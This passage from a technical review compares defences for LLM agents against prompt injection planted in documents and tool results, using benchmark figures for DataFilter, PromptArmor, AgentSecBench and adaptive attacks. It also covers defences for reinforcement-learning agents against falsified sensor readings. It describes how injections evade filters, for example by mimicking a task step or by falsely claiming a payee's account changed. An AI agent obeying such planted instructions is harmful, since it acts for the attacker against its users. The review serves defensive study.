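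On the SEP benchmark, which plants instructions in the material supplied with general requests, six types of attack succeeded against an undefended Llama 3.1 8B in 69% to 95% of cases. DataFilter cut this to between 2.4% and 4.6%. With PromptArmor, the success rate ranged from 1.7% to 58.5%, so its near-perfect results on AgentDojo did not carry over to every type of attack.

On InjecAgent, a benchmark of planted instructions in tool results, DataFilter reduced the success rate of one attack on GPT-4o from 34.4% to 2.0% and of another from 38.6% to 0%. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general requests without attacks, judges preferred GPT-4o's answers to a reference model's in 54.0% of cases without a defence and 54.1% with DataFilter. But only 208 of the 805 requests came with data to filter, so this is a weak test of whether DataFilter deletes useful text.

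Wang and colleagues estimate that DataFilter adds about half a second and less than $0.0005 per task. It works poorly when the user's request is very long, so the developer has to supply a shorter version of it.

### Comparing defences on the same attack and a harmless twin

A filter can stop every attack by deleting everything. One early version of DataFilter, which did not receive the user's request, came close to doing so. It deleted every sentence that resembled an instruction, including many that the agent needed, and no attack on AgentDojo succeeded against it as a result.

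*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) is designed to expose such defences. It pairs each attacked text with a harmless version that has the same user request and permitted content but no planted material. It runs the same attacks against every defence, because weaker attacks would make a defence look better than it is. The tests cover instructions planted in a document, another customer's secret among the retrieved records, and tool results containing requests for a forbidden action.

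For each defence, they calculate the attacker's advantage:

advantage = (share of attacked texts that lead to a violation) − (share of harmless twins that do)

A violation is an answer that contains a marker, secret or action the attacker wanted. The researchers also score usefulness on the harmless twins as the share of expected words that appear in the answer, with a penalty for refusing. A defence that refused every request would have an advantage of zero, but its usefulness would also be close to zero.

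A simple filter that replaced lines matching suspicious patterns reduced average attack success from 37.5% to 4.2% and left the usefulness score unchanged at 0.361. Combining it with access controls and markers around untrusted text stopped all the attacks but lowered the usefulness score to 0.335.

Alpay and Alpay also checked whether the model could still see the planted material after filtering. In the document test, the filter left it in place in three of eight cases, but no attack succeeded, because the models ignored these instructions even without a defence. The lack of successful attacks is therefore not evidence that the filter works. In the tool test, 94% of attacks succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with the filter, which removed the forbidden request every time.

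The experiment is too small to rank defences. It used two small models, eight cases per test and attacks that did not adapt to the defences, and it measured usefulness crudely, by counting expected words. The paired design is more valuable than the scores, and it shows that a result such as PromptArmor's 0% attack success is incomplete without a matching figure for harmless texts.

### Attackers who adapt to the filter

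Detectors for images performed badly once attackers took them into account (see "Detecting that a reading is false"). Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same for language models. They attacked 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates close to zero in their original evaluations. Four were detectors that block suspicious text instead of deleting part of it. Attacks adapted to each detector succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth.

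On AgentDojo, the kind of attack Nasr and colleagues used succeeded in 100% of cases with no defence, 93% with PromptArmor and 83% with DataFilter. A member of their team supplied these results to Wang and colleagues, as the team's own paper did not cover either defence.

Far fewer attacks had succeeded in weaker tests. Shi and colleagues searched automatically for injections that would get past PromptArmor, and only 0.34% succeeded. Wang and colleagues wrote injections aimed at DataFilter by hand, and at most 1% succeeded. The stronger attack assumes that the attacker knows the system and its defences, which Wang and colleagues call unrealistic but useful as a worst case. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having as one layer of protection, because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

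Wang and colleagues observed that the injections that got past DataFilter could look like a necessary step in the user's task. Such injections lack the mismatch with the user's request that both filters rely on. If the planted text is exactly what an honest source might have written, no filter can identify it from the text alone (see "Inferring the true state from history and spare sensors").

### Replies in 2026

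Some newer defences rewrite text before the agent reads it. *CausalArmor* (2026) has a model rewrite a tool's output to keep only the facts relevant to the user's request. *VIGIL* (2026) rewrites tool descriptions, turning commands into neutral statements of what each tool does. Rewriting can preserve useful information that deletion would lose, but the model doing the rewriting might also alter a true fact. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) instead deletes whole sentences. It starts from one suspicious sentence and adds suspicious neighbours, to remove instructions spread over several sentences.

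*MINE* (2026) deletes suspicious passages and includes a test against an attacker who knows its algorithm and settings. Two rival defences kept attack success low in this test only by discarding text the model needed, which cut their accuracy to 6.2% and 9.8% on one set of questions. The paper calls MINE the only usable defence under this attack, but MINE's own developers designed the attack, and the gap between PromptArmor's two results under adaptive attack is a reason to wait for outside tests.

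*CounterSteer* (2026) tests defences against an attacker that repeatedly rewrites each injection and tries it on the running agent. With PromptGuard 2, which the paper describes as the strongest filter that preserves usefulness, the agent was almost as vulnerable as with no defence. The paper's own method, which changes the activity inside the model and leaves the injected text in place, cut attack success to about a quarter of the undefended level.

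*SPILLWAY* (2026) removes text with fixed rules instead of a model, so an attacker cannot use prompt injection to make the filter leave an instruction in place. Some rules match a benchmark's injection template, so good scores on that benchmark might not carry over to attacks with other wording. Another rule removes any claim that a payee's account has changed, along with the new account details. A filter that looked only for instructions would miss a false claim of this kind.

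SPILLWAY also checks the target of each action separately, in case an injection gets past the rules. This check can block a harmful action, but it cannot undo the injection's effect on the model, which may keep following the attacker's instructions instead of doing the user's task.

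## When the defender assumes the wrong budget

Filters for injected text work without a numerical attack budget, but most defences for images, sensors and network reports depend on one. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) assumes that every false reading lies within a fixed ℓ∞ distance ε of the true one, and cites six earlier papers that assume the same. A real attacker does not have to keep to the defender's number. If the assumed budget is too small, the defender may rule out the true state. If it is too large, the defender must allow for states that the attacker could not have disguised, and the agent may become too cautious.

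### Correcting fewer flips to detect more

Error-correcting codes give an exact rule for flipped readings. Only some strings of bits count as valid. If any two valid readings differ in at least d places, a defender can correct up to t flips and still detect up to s flips (where s is at least t) whenever

t + s < d

After s flips, the altered reading differs from every valid reading except the true one in at least d − s places. The rule makes d − s larger than t, so a defender who corrects at most t flips cannot turn the altered reading into a wrong valid one.

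Suppose five sensors all report whether the same door is open. The valid readings are 00000 and 11111, so d = 5. The true reading is 00000, but the attacker flips three bits to show 11100. A defender who corrects up to two flips changes this to 11111, which increases the number of wrong bits from three to five. A defender who corrects only one flip finds no valid reading within one flip and raises an alarm.

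| Most flips the defender corrects | Most flips it is sure to notice | Response to 11100 (three flips) | Response to 11110 (four flips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | Alarm | Alarm |
| 1 | 3 | Alarm | Wrong repair |
| 2 | 2 | Wrong repair | Wrong repair |

The defender who corrects two flips never raises an alarm, because each of the 32 possible readings is within two flips of a valid one. The defender who corrects only one flip accepts or repairs 12 of the 32 and raises an alarm for the other 20. Correcting fewer flips therefore guards against underestimating the attacker, as long as the agent can act safely after an alarm. It doesn't help if the attacker flips all five bits, which no defender can detect.

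The rule is only useful when valid readings are far apart. On the computer network that the inversion defence protects, a node may be healthy or compromised while everything else stays the same, so two valid readings can differ in a single bit (d = 1). The defender then can't correct or detect anything by checking only whether a reading is valid. Running three separate monitoring programs on every node would raise d to 3, which is enough to correct one false report or detect two.

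The inversion defence relies on Q-values instead, and it always changes k′ readings of each kind. If the attacker falsifies k of each kind, between 2|k − k′| and 2(k + k′) readings are wrong after the repair. Once k′ is more than twice k, even a perfect search adds more errors than it removes. Misjudging k by more than Han and colleagues tested could therefore do serious damage. For example, if the defender assumes ten of each kind and the attacker falsifies two, at least 16 readings are wrong after the repair, compared with four before it.

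### When the belief set leaves out the truth

The same problem arises with distances. Suppose a delivery robot needs at least one metre of clear floor to move safely. If it allows for sensor readings that are up to ε′ metres too high, it should move only when the sensor reports at least 1 + ε′ metres. With ε′ = 0.5, it moves at a reading of 2 metres, but if the attacker can add 1.2 metres, an obstacle may be only 0.8 metres away. With ε′ = 3, the robot is safe from this attacker, but it stops unless the sensor reports at least four clear metres, so it may hardly move in a crowded building.

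A defender can use history to detect that it has underestimated the attacker's budget, but only if the false readings contradict each other. In the corridor example from "Inferring the true state from history and spare sensors", the robot moves one or two squares at a time, and the attacker can shift the reported position by up to two squares. The robot moves from square 10 to 11 and then to 13. The table shows the belief set after the second move for three assumed budgets and two attacks.

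| Assumed budget | Readings of 12, 10 and 15 | Readings of 12, 13 and 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (too small) | No squares left after the first move | 14 to 16 |
| 2 (correct) | 13 and 14 | 13 to 17 |
| 4 (too large) | 11 to 16 | 11 to 19 |

With an assumed budget of 1, the readings 12, 10 and 15 leave the defender with no candidate squares, which shows that something is wrong. The readings 12, 13 and 15 are each two squares too high, but they leave three candidates at every step, none of which is the true square. An attacker who exceeds the assumed budget can therefore avoid an alarm by lying consistently.

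Overestimating the budget never excludes the true square, but it leaves six candidates instead of two in one case and nine instead of five in the other. An agent that prepares for the worst of nine positions has to avoid more dangers than one that considers five.

### What the bound on caution can and cannot do

Sun and Zheng's bound on the loss of a cautious agent compares its value under attack with the best possible value when there is no attack. The gap is at most

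(1+γ)/(1−γ)² × Δ, where Δ = 2εγK

and K is the most that a Q-value can change when the state moves by one unit. Because Δ is proportional to ε, doubling the attack budget doubles the bound. At γ = 0.9, the first factor is 1.9/0.01 = 190. It builds up in three steps:

1. The agent chooses its action for the worst state it imagines, which can be up to 2ε from the true one. This adds an error of at most Δ to each update of the Q-values.
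2. Over many updates, these errors add up to at most Δ/(1−γ), which is 10Δ.
3. An agent that acts on Q-values with an error of 10Δ loses at most (2γ × 10Δ + Δ)/(1−γ) = 190Δ.

Each step assumes the worst case, and the resulting bound is very loose. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the agent's total can never exceed 10 at γ = 0.9, so a bound of 10 or more is uninformative. To get below 10, Δ must be less than 0.053. Even if moving by ε changed only the reward and had no effect on what happens next, the reward would have to change by less than 3% of the maximum for the bound to fall below 10.

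The theorem also assumes that the agent knows the attacker's ε. Repeating the proof with a separate assumed budget ε′ replaces 2ε with the larger of 2ε and ε + ε′. The paper does not include this calculation. If the attacker can shift a reading by 0.1 and the defender assumes 0.5, this quantity rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and the bound triples. An underestimate leaves the bound unchanged, even at ε′ = 0, when the agent treats every reading as correct.

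Trusting a false reading has the same guarantee as guarding against it because the proof assumes that Q-values change only gradually from one state to the next, so a slightly wrong reading can do only limited harm. The bound therefore limits how much caution can hurt performance, but it doesn't show that caution helps. The evidence that it helps comes from experiments such as those in Gridworld.

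### Testing one policy against larger attacks

Sun and Zheng tested several agents in Pong against three sizes of PA-AD, the learned attack. They trained DP-DQN-O, the slower version of their diffusion defence, only on attacks of up to 1/255 per pixel.

| Largest change per pixel | Ordinary DQN | SA-DQN | WocaR-DQN | DP-DQN-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 21 | 21 | 21 | 19.9 |
| 1/255 | −18.2 | 21 | 21 | 19.9 |
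| 3/255 | −19 | 18.7 | 19.7 | 19.9 |
| 15/255 | −21 | −20 | −21 | 19.3 |

SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN were slightly better than DP-DQN-O at an attack budget of 1/255 but lost almost every point at 15/255. DP-DQN-O's score fell by less than a point between those budgets. The pattern was similar in Freeway, where SA-DQN's score fell from 20.1 to 9.5 and then to 0, while DP-DQN-O's stayed between 28.3 and 28.8.

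According to Sun and Zheng, SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN need the attack budget before training starts, and a policy trained for 1/255 does not withstand larger attacks. Even with the right budget, both methods might have failed at 15/255, because they use interval bound propagation. This technique replaces each pixel with the range of values it could have under attack and passes these ranges through the network layer by layer. The ranges quickly become wider than the values an attack can actually produce. For example, suppose two neurons both copy a pixel that lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always 0, but the technique treats the copies as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. A larger budget makes the starting ranges wider, so the final ranges are a poorer guide to what an attacker can do.

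DP-DQN-O's diffusion model ran more reverse steps against the largest attack, so its results don't quite test a defender who knows nothing about the attack. A defender could use many steps from the start, since extra steps did no harm in Freeway, but this would slow the agent. The sweep covers only changes to pixel brightness, so it does not apply to attacks such as SHIFT that redraw the scene.

### A budget hidden in the number of denoising steps

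Yang and Xu's DMBP, which repairs robot readings, appears at first to need no assumed budget. In fact, the choice of how many denoising steps to run contains one. To run k steps, DMBP multiplies the suspect reading by √Aₖ and treats the result as a true reading to which the diffusion process has added k steps of noise. A short calculation shows that this is right only if the errors in the reading have a standard deviation of

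σ = √((1−Aₖ)/Aₖ)

For example, the defender assumes errors of about 0.25 if Aₖ is 0.94, and errors of 0.50 if Aₖ is 0.80. If the assumed σ is too small, the network leaves part of the perturbation in the observation. If it is too large, the network removes part of the true reading as noise and replaces it with whatever is likely given the history.

Tests in *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* show how much the best setting can vary from one environment to another:

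| Environment | Best assumed noise level |
|---|---|
| Robot in a kitchen | 0.05 |
| Medium maze | 0.15 |
| Large maze | 0.25 |
| Four-legged robot in a small maze | 0.5 |

The best level was ten times as high in the last environment as in the first, and it differed even between the medium and large versions of the same maze. These tests used steady sensor offsets, which a forecast partly corrected before DMBP received the readings. They therefore show that DMBP is sensitive to its settings, but not how well it would work against an attacker.

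This seems to conflict with the Freeway result, in which extra steps did no harm, but the difference probably comes from the type of observation. Most of a game screen is fixed background, so a diffusion model can learn that background exactly and restore it however many steps it runs. A robot's joint angle or map position can take many plausible values, so too much denoising can replace the true value with a more common one.

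Knowing ε is not always enough to choose the best setting, which can also depend on the kind of attack. In the faster version of their Pong defence, Sun and Zheng add random noise before denoising. As the attack grew from 1/255 to 15/255, they raised this noise from 3/255 to 10/255 against PGD but lowered it from 3/255 to 1/255 against MinBest.

### What a certificate guarantees

A robustness certificate is a proved lower limit on how well a policy will do against any attack within a stated budget. Li and colleagues compute such limits in four steps:

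1. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to every reading before the policy uses it. This makes the policy's response to a small perturbation less abrupt.
2. Work out how different the noisy readings can be with and without the attack. One measure, the total variation distance, is at most 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1, where Φ(x) is the probability that a random draw from a standard bell curve is below x.
3. Run the policy many times without an attack and record the rewards.
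4. Find the worst average result that is possible if the attacked runs differ from the recorded ones by no more than this amount. Subtract a margin for chance, so that the limit is valid with a probability of at least 99%.

A simplified version of the guarantee shows how it weakens. Suppose a run's total reward is between 0 and 1 and the noisy policy averages 0.9 without an attack. An attack can lower this average by at most the total variation distance.

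| Attack budget ε | Largest total variation distance | Guaranteed average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| σ | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| 2σ | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 4σ | 0.95 | 0 |

A certificate for ε = σ guarantees nothing against an attack of 2σ. The agent might still average 0.9 or fail completely. But the defender can compute a new certificate for 2σ without retraining the policy. In Li and colleagues' tests, the guaranteed value never rose as ε increased. A defender who does not know the true budget can therefore look for the attack size at which the guarantee falls below an acceptable level.

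Adding more random noise makes the guarantee weaken more slowly as the perturbation grows, because a perturbation of a given size is then smaller relative to σ. But the noise also makes it harder for the agent to act well, and the guarantee applies only to the policy with the noise added.

#### Reading the radius correctly

A defender can also underestimate the attacker by misreading the certificate. Because Li and colleagues' ε is a total for the whole run, an attacker who shifts each reading by 0.05 in the ℓ2 norm reaches 0.05 × √400 = 1 after 400 steps. That is the largest value they tested in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. Under the ℓ1 norm, the same attack would total 20.

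The proof that links the budget to the distance between runs also assumes that the attacker changes only the first reading. Li and colleagues argue that this still captures long-term effects, because the first reading influences everything that follows. They also cite an earlier proof, for a related certificate, that the worst-case attacker uses the whole budget at the start. That result supports the assumption, but their own proof does not cover an attacker who spreads the changes over many steps.

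Other certificates apply to a single decision. Li and colleagues describe a method called CROP that calculates, for each reading, a radius within which no perturbation can change the agent's action. The radius depends on the gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions. If the gap is 3 and each Q-value can change by at most 10 per unit of distance, no perturbation smaller than 3/(2 × 10) = 0.15 can reverse their order. When the radius is small, even a slight underestimate of the attacker could matter, so the agent could slow down or check another sensor.

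#### Why the best amount of caution depends on the budget

Li and colleagues found that training agents to avoid risk improved their certificates most when the attack budget was large. They explain this with the example of a machine that wears out. Its condition runs from 0 (like new) to 10, and at each step the agent can leave it alone or repair it. A repair costs 2 before the condition reaches 9 and 5 after that. The best policy is to repair the machine once its condition passes a threshold, which is lower for a more cautious agent.

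An agent with a repair threshold of 7 leaves a badly worn machine running if the attacker reports its condition as 6.5 instead of 8.5. An agent with a threshold of 5 would repair it despite the false reading. But an agent with a threshold of 1 would keep paying for unnecessary repairs, which is why too much caution lowered the guaranteed value in the tests. A defender who trains for a much larger attack than the real one risks the same loss.

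### Raising or estimating the budget

Curriculum training starts with a small assumed budget and raises it as the agent improves. This can help the agent learn to withstand strong attacks, because an agent that faces them from the start may fail too often to learn much. However, the defender still has to choose the final budget, and a policy that suits large attacks may be too cautious for small ones.

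Estimating the budget from the readings is harder. In the corridor, the defender can look for the smallest budget that leaves at least one candidate. For the readings 12, 10 and 15, that budget is 2, which happens to be correct. But the readings 12, 13 and 15 match a robot that started on square 12 and moved one square, then two, so the smallest budget is zero even though every reading is wrong by two. This method gives only a minimum, and an attacker whose false readings are consistent with each other can keep it low.

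A steady error can still become visible when the agent runs into something. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* uses this idea to correct sensors with an unknown offset, which stays the same during a run but changes from one run to the next. Its method, FORL, works as follows:

1. Before the run, use a forecasting model to predict the offset from those of earlier runs.
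2. During the run, record each action and how much the reading changed. A constant offset cancels out of these changes.
3. Use a diffusion model to generate positions that fit the recorded changes. If the agent moved north three times and then hit a wall, for example, it must have started three steps south of a wall.
4. For each coordinate, choose the forecast that comes closest to one of these positions.

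In the large maze, the average score was 3.5 with no correction, 7.1 with the forecast alone, 12.1 with the forecast and DMBP, and 38.8 with FORL. RORL, which trains the agent to tolerate small perturbations, still needed an estimate of the offset. It scored 2.8 on its own and 71.9 with FORL. When the researchers varied the size of the offsets, an uncorrected agent's score had already dropped sharply at a quarter of the full size, while FORL's fell gradually as the offsets grew.

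FORL relies on earlier offsets to make its forecasts. Without them, the diffusion model could still estimate positions, and across five maze tasks it scored about two and a half times as much as the uncorrected agent. The full method scored nearly twice as much as the diffusion model alone. The offsets came from records of real-world changes that did not respond to the agent. An attacker could instead change the offset at every step, so that it no longer cancels out, or choose one that fits the layout of the maze.

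Sun and Zheng suggest, but have not tested, a more general approach: adapting a trained policy to the actual attack using readings collected after deployment. They suspect that no fixed policy can be best against every type of attack, which would explain why their defence does slightly worse than SA-DQN against weak attacks. However, an attacker can exploit this adaptation by making small changes while the defender collects readings, then large ones once the defender has lowered the assumed budget.

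## What the defence costs when there is no attack

An agent may run for months without anyone falsifying its readings, and its defence affects it all that time. The costs come from four sources:

- needless repairs, in which the defender changes a true reading and the agent acts on the changed one
- a cautious policy, which the agent follows even when every reading is true
- training, which may take longer or produce a worse policy
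- delay, because checking and repairing a reading takes time

### Scores without an attack

Sun and Zheng tested several defences on the same tasks. The table shows average scores over ten episodes without an attacker, followed by the standard deviation. DP-DQN-O is the slower version of their diffusion defence, and DP-DQN-F is the faster one. Radial-DQN trains an agent to tolerate false readings by adding a penalty for the loss that a perturbation could cause.

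| Agent | Freeway | Pong | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence (DQN) | 34 ± 0.1 | 21 ± 0 | 156.5 ± 90.2 |
| SA-DQN | 30 ± 0 | 21 ± 0 | 20.8 ± 140 |
| WocaR-DQN | 31.2 ± 0.4 | 21 ± 0 | −63 ± 88 |
| Radial-DQN | 33.4 ± 0.5 | 21 ± 0 | −100 ± 0 |
| DP-DQN-O | 28.8 ± 1.1 | 19.9 ± 0.3 | – |
| DP-DQN-F | 31.2 ± 1.0 | 20.8 ± 0.4 | – |
| BP-DQN | – | – | 163 ± 26 |

In Freeway with no attack, every defence lowered the score, by between 0.6 points (Radial-DQN) and 5.2 points (DP-DQN-O). When PGD changed each pixel by up to 15/255, DP-DQN-O scored 28.9, about the same as with no attack, so the whole gap between this agent and the undefended one comes from the defence.

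The Gridworld averages are harder to interpret because the spreads are so large. Nine runs of 185 points and one failure at −100 would give an average of 156.5 and a standard deviation of 90, almost exactly the undefended DQN's figures. If that is what happened, the DQN usually reached the gold in about 15 steps. BP-DQN's smaller spread rules out any failure at −100, but its average of 163 means it took about 37 steps. Its caution may have made its routes longer while preventing the occasional failure, though neither effect is visible from the averages alone. Ten episodes are too few to be sure.

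In Freeway, by contrast, the spreads are too small for chance to explain a gap of five points. However, they measure only differences between episodes, not how much a score would change if Sun and Zheng trained the same kind of agent again.

Xiong and colleagues averaged the reward over 100 runs for each of their ten robot agents. With the defence running and no attack, the agents kept 91% to 100% of their original reward. The HalfCheetah TD3 agent lost the most, earning 8,935 instead of about 9,800.

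They also compared their agents with ATLA, which trains the agent under attack. The fairest comparison is with their PPO agents, because ATLA also uses PPO. Without an attack, the defended PPO agents scored 4% to 21% higher than ATLA's on four robots and about half a percent lower on Hopper.

### Repairing every reading or only after an alarm

Xiong and colleagues' defence preserves the agent's performance well when there is no attack, because it passes most true readings to the agent unchanged. The detector correctly classified at least 95% of true readings for every agent, so a run of 1,000 readings had at most about 50 false alarms on average. A false alarm does limited harm, because the denoiser has learned to leave true readings as they are. DP-DQN, by contrast, repairs every reading, so any flaw in its diffusion model affects the agent at every step.

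The comparison between the two is indirect, since they protect different agents in different tasks and DP-DQN also follows a cautious policy. But a simple example shows why constant repair can be worse. Suppose a robot approaches a wall at half a metre per step, and its last three distance readings are 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 metres. One common defence replaces every reading with the average of the last three, which is 1.5. Another uses a detector and replaces only suspicious readings, each with the last one that seemed clean. If the detector wrongly flags the 1.0 reading, the replacement is also 1.5. Both defences then put the wall half a metre too far away, but averaging does so at every step and the detector only after a false alarm.

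*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) benchmarked seven defences, including both of these. It combined them with three kinds of attack on agents in Lunar Lander and the Highway driving simulator, in 192 configurations. Some commonly used defences did more harm than the attacks they were meant to stop. Averaging the last three readings consistently did well, so errors like the half-metre one in the example must matter less in these tasks, perhaps because their readings change little from one step to the next.

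All seven defences change the readings of an agent that trained without them, which may explain some of the harm. One rounds each number to 16 levels, so the agent has to act on coarser readings than it trained on. An agent that trains on altered readings can get used to them. When Luu and colleagues rounded every reading during both training and testing, the average Freeway score without an attack fell only from 33.9 to 33.5 with learned rounding and to 33.2 with evenly spaced rounding. Han and colleagues' agents also usually learned the best policy without an attack, even though the inversion defence changed readings at every step.

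If a defence repairs observations only after an alarm, the agent has no protection against attacks the detector misses. A detector set to miss very little raises more false alarms. For the Hopper PPO agent under the "opposite" attack, Xiong and colleagues' detector missed almost nothing but had an F1 score of only 0.82. These figures imply that about 30% of its alarms were false.

### How often an alarm is right

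When attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1% of readings are false, and that the detector flags 99% of the false readings and 5% of the true ones. Out of 10,000 readings, it would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False readings | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| True readings | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Only 99 of the 594 alarms, or one in six, are correct. The defender repairs five true readings for every false one, so the defence is worthwhile only if repairing a false reading prevents more than five times as much harm as repairing a true one causes. Repairing every reading would change 99 true readings for every false one. Compared with that, using the detector avoids 95% of the needless repairs but misses one false reading in 100.

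The same detector's alarms are much more reliable during an attack. If half of all readings are false, 95% of its alarms are right. Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the few attacks it still misses. In the original example, where 99% of readings are true, lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would make half of the alarms right.

The defender could also wait for two alarms in a row. Suppose the attack covers both readings and the detector's errors are independent. The chance that two alarms are right is then

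0.01 × 0.99² / (0.01 × 0.99² + 0.99 × 0.05²) ≈ 80%

In practice the improvement would probably be smaller, because whatever makes one true reading look suspicious, such as an unusual corner of a room, is often still there at the next step. Waiting also leaves the agent unprotected for one step, which may be enough for the attack to succeed.

### How common attacks must be for a defence to pay

A defence that costs a few points in every quiet episode can still be worthwhile if attacks are common enough. Suppose an attacker interferes with a share p of all episodes. Let c be the points the defence loses in an episode without an attack, and let b be the points it saves in an episode with one. The defence raises the average score if p × b is more than (1 − p) × c, which is true when

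p > c / (b + c)

In Sun and Zheng's Freeway experiments, for example, the undefended DQN scored 34 without an attack and 0 when PGD changed each pixel by up to 15/255. DP-DQN-O scored 28.8 without the attack and 28.9 with it, so the defence loses 5.2 points when there is no attack (c) and gains 28.9 when there is one (b). The break-even rate is 5.2/34.1, so the defence raises the average score if an attacker interferes with more than about 15% of episodes. The table repeats the calculation for the other defences.

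| Defence in Freeway | Points lost without an attack | Points saved under attack | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-DQN-O | 5.2 | 28.9 | 15% |
| DP-DQN-F | 2.8 | 30.7 | 8% |
| WocaR-DQN | 2.8 | 21.6 | 11% |
| Radial-DQN | 0.6 | 21.6 | 3% |
| SA-DQN | 4.0 | 0 | never pays |

A defence that does better than no defence may still do worse than one that loses fewer points without an attack. DP-DQN-F scores 2.2 points less than Radial-DQN without an attack and 9.1 points more under attack, so it is the better choice only if attacks affect more than about one episode in five. This result depends on the game. In Freeway, an agent that always moves forward earns about 21 points, roughly what Radial-DQN scored under this attack. In Pong, where ignoring the screen earns nothing, Radial-DQN scored −21 under the same attack.

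#### What the calculation assumes

The calculation weights every point equally, but a driver would not accept one crash in exchange for several slightly faster journeys. If a point lost under attack matters ten times as much as a point lost at other times, DP-DQN-O's break-even rate falls from 15% to about 2%.

It also assumes that the attacker uses PGD throughout an episode and doesn't respond to the defence. Other attacks give very different results. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, the undefended DQN scored 12.2 in Freeway and the DP-DQN agent scored 10.6 when SHIFT-I attacked every step. The difference is well within the spread of the scores, but it gives no reason to use the defence. When SHIFT-O attacked a quarter of the steps, DP-DQN scored 28.0 and the undefended agent 19.6. The defence adds only 8.4 points there, and the break-even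 rate rises to 25% or 38%, depending on which version's clean loss is used.

Each score is based on ten episodes, so DP-DQN-O's true break-even rate against PGD could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 17%. The calculation also leaves out training time and delay.

A detector could make the defence worthwhile at much lower attack rates. Suppose the agent normally runs as an ordinary DQN, and a detector decides at the start of each episode whether to switch to DP-DQN-O. If it switches needlessly in 5% of episodes without an attack and catches 90% of attacks, the average loss without an attack falls to 0.26 points and the average gain under attack falls to 26 points. The break-even attack rate is then 1%. Real detectors need evidence before they can raise an alarm, so they would gain less.

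### Longer and worse training

The table shows how long Sun and Zheng's agents took to train on a computer with one graphics card and how quickly they processed readings afterwards.

| Task and agent | Training time | Readings per second | Time per reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, SA-DQN | 3 hours | 607 | 1.6 ms |
| Gridworld, WocaR-DQN | 3.5 hours | 721 | 1.4 ms |
| Gridworld, BP-DQN | 9.1 hours | 192 | 5.2 ms |
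| Pong, SA-DQN | 38 hours | 502 | 2.0 ms |
| Pong, WocaR-DQN | 50 hours | 635 | 1.6 ms |
| Pong, DP-DQN-O | 49.5 hours | 6.6 | 152 ms |
| Pong, DP-DQN-F | 43 hours | 93 | 11 ms |

In Pong, DP-DQN's training time includes 18 hours for training an ordinary DQN, which an undefended agent needs anyway. The defence adds 31.5 hours for DP-DQN-O and 25 for DP-DQN-F, compared with about 20 for SA-DQN. Training the diffusion model takes only 1 to 1.5 hours. Most of the extra time is spent retraining the agent to choose actions cautiously from repaired frames.

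Some defences are slow to train even on tasks without images. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* reports that GRAD and PROTECTED, two defences based on game theory, each take more than 20 hours to train on simulated robots. The inversion defence also slows training.

Simpler methods slow training much less. In Luu and colleagues' tests on a walking robot, learned rounding made each training update 5% slower, while a penalty like SA-DQN's made it 48% slower.

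A defence may also produce a worse policy if the agent cannot train on true readings. When Sun and Zheng trained their agents under attack, the agents scored lower even in tests without an attack. BP-DQN averaged 102 in Gridworld instead of 163, and its standard deviation rose from 26 to 110. DP-DQN-F scored 29.4 in Freeway instead of 31.2. The smaller loss in Freeway fits the earlier finding that diffusion can undo small pixel changes more easily than false positions.

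### Delay at each step

A correct repair is of little use if it arrives after the agent has to act. At normal speed, a Pong agent has about 67 milliseconds for each decision. DP-DQN-O takes 152 milliseconds, more than twice that, while DP-DQN-F takes only 11. The delay doesn't affect scores in a simulated game, because the program can pause until the agent has decided, but a real robot would keep moving in the meantime.

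*DBLP* (2025) also reduces the number of steps in diffusion repair. It trains a model to do in very few steps what earlier models did in many, and reports a time of 0.2 seconds per image. It was designed for repairing images in general and does not involve an agent. That time is longer than DP-DQN-F's on Pong, but Pong frames are small and grey, so the two times are not directly comparable. The paper describes 0.2 seconds as fast enough for real-time use, which may be true for sorting photographs but may not be for driving, since a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels almost three metres in that time.

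The 2026 patch defence RECLAIM, which uses no diffusion model, is slower still at 0.55 seconds per step.

Repairing only after an alarm reduces the average delay. If a detector flags 5% of true readings and each repair takes 152 milliseconds, repairs add an average of 7.6 milliseconds per reading when there is no attack. But a system with a fixed deadline has to allow for its slowest step, which still includes the full 152-millisecond repair. During an attack, most steps could be that slow, and an attacker could trigger alarms just to slow the agent down.

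### Is some loss unavoidable?

In some environments, any protection has to lower clean performance. The three-state ring from "How false readings mislead an agent" is one of them, because the attacker can report any state as any other. Suppose the agent takes the action that suits its reading with probability q, where q is at least 0.5, and the other action the rest of the time. With γ = 0.99, its total reward is

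100q without an attack, and 100(1 − q) under the worst attack

At q = 1, the agent earns 100 without an attack and nothing under attack. At q = 0.75, it earns 75 without an attack and 25 under attack. Each point the agent gains under attack lowers what it earns without one by a point. The original paper does not include this calculation, but the trade-off there has the same cause. The attacker can make the readings worthless, so the agent can protect itself only by relying on them less. With a second sensor that the attacker could not falsify, the agent could earn 100 in both cases.

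Small pixel changes, however, leave enough information to identify the true state, so a defence can protect the agent with almost no loss of score when there is no attack, as SA-DQN did in Pong against attacks of 1/255. Luu and colleagues combined Radial with learned rounding in Freeway and got an average score of 33.9 without an attack, the same as with no defence. Under attacks of up to 5/255 per pixel, the combination still scored 32.4, while the undefended agent scored 0.

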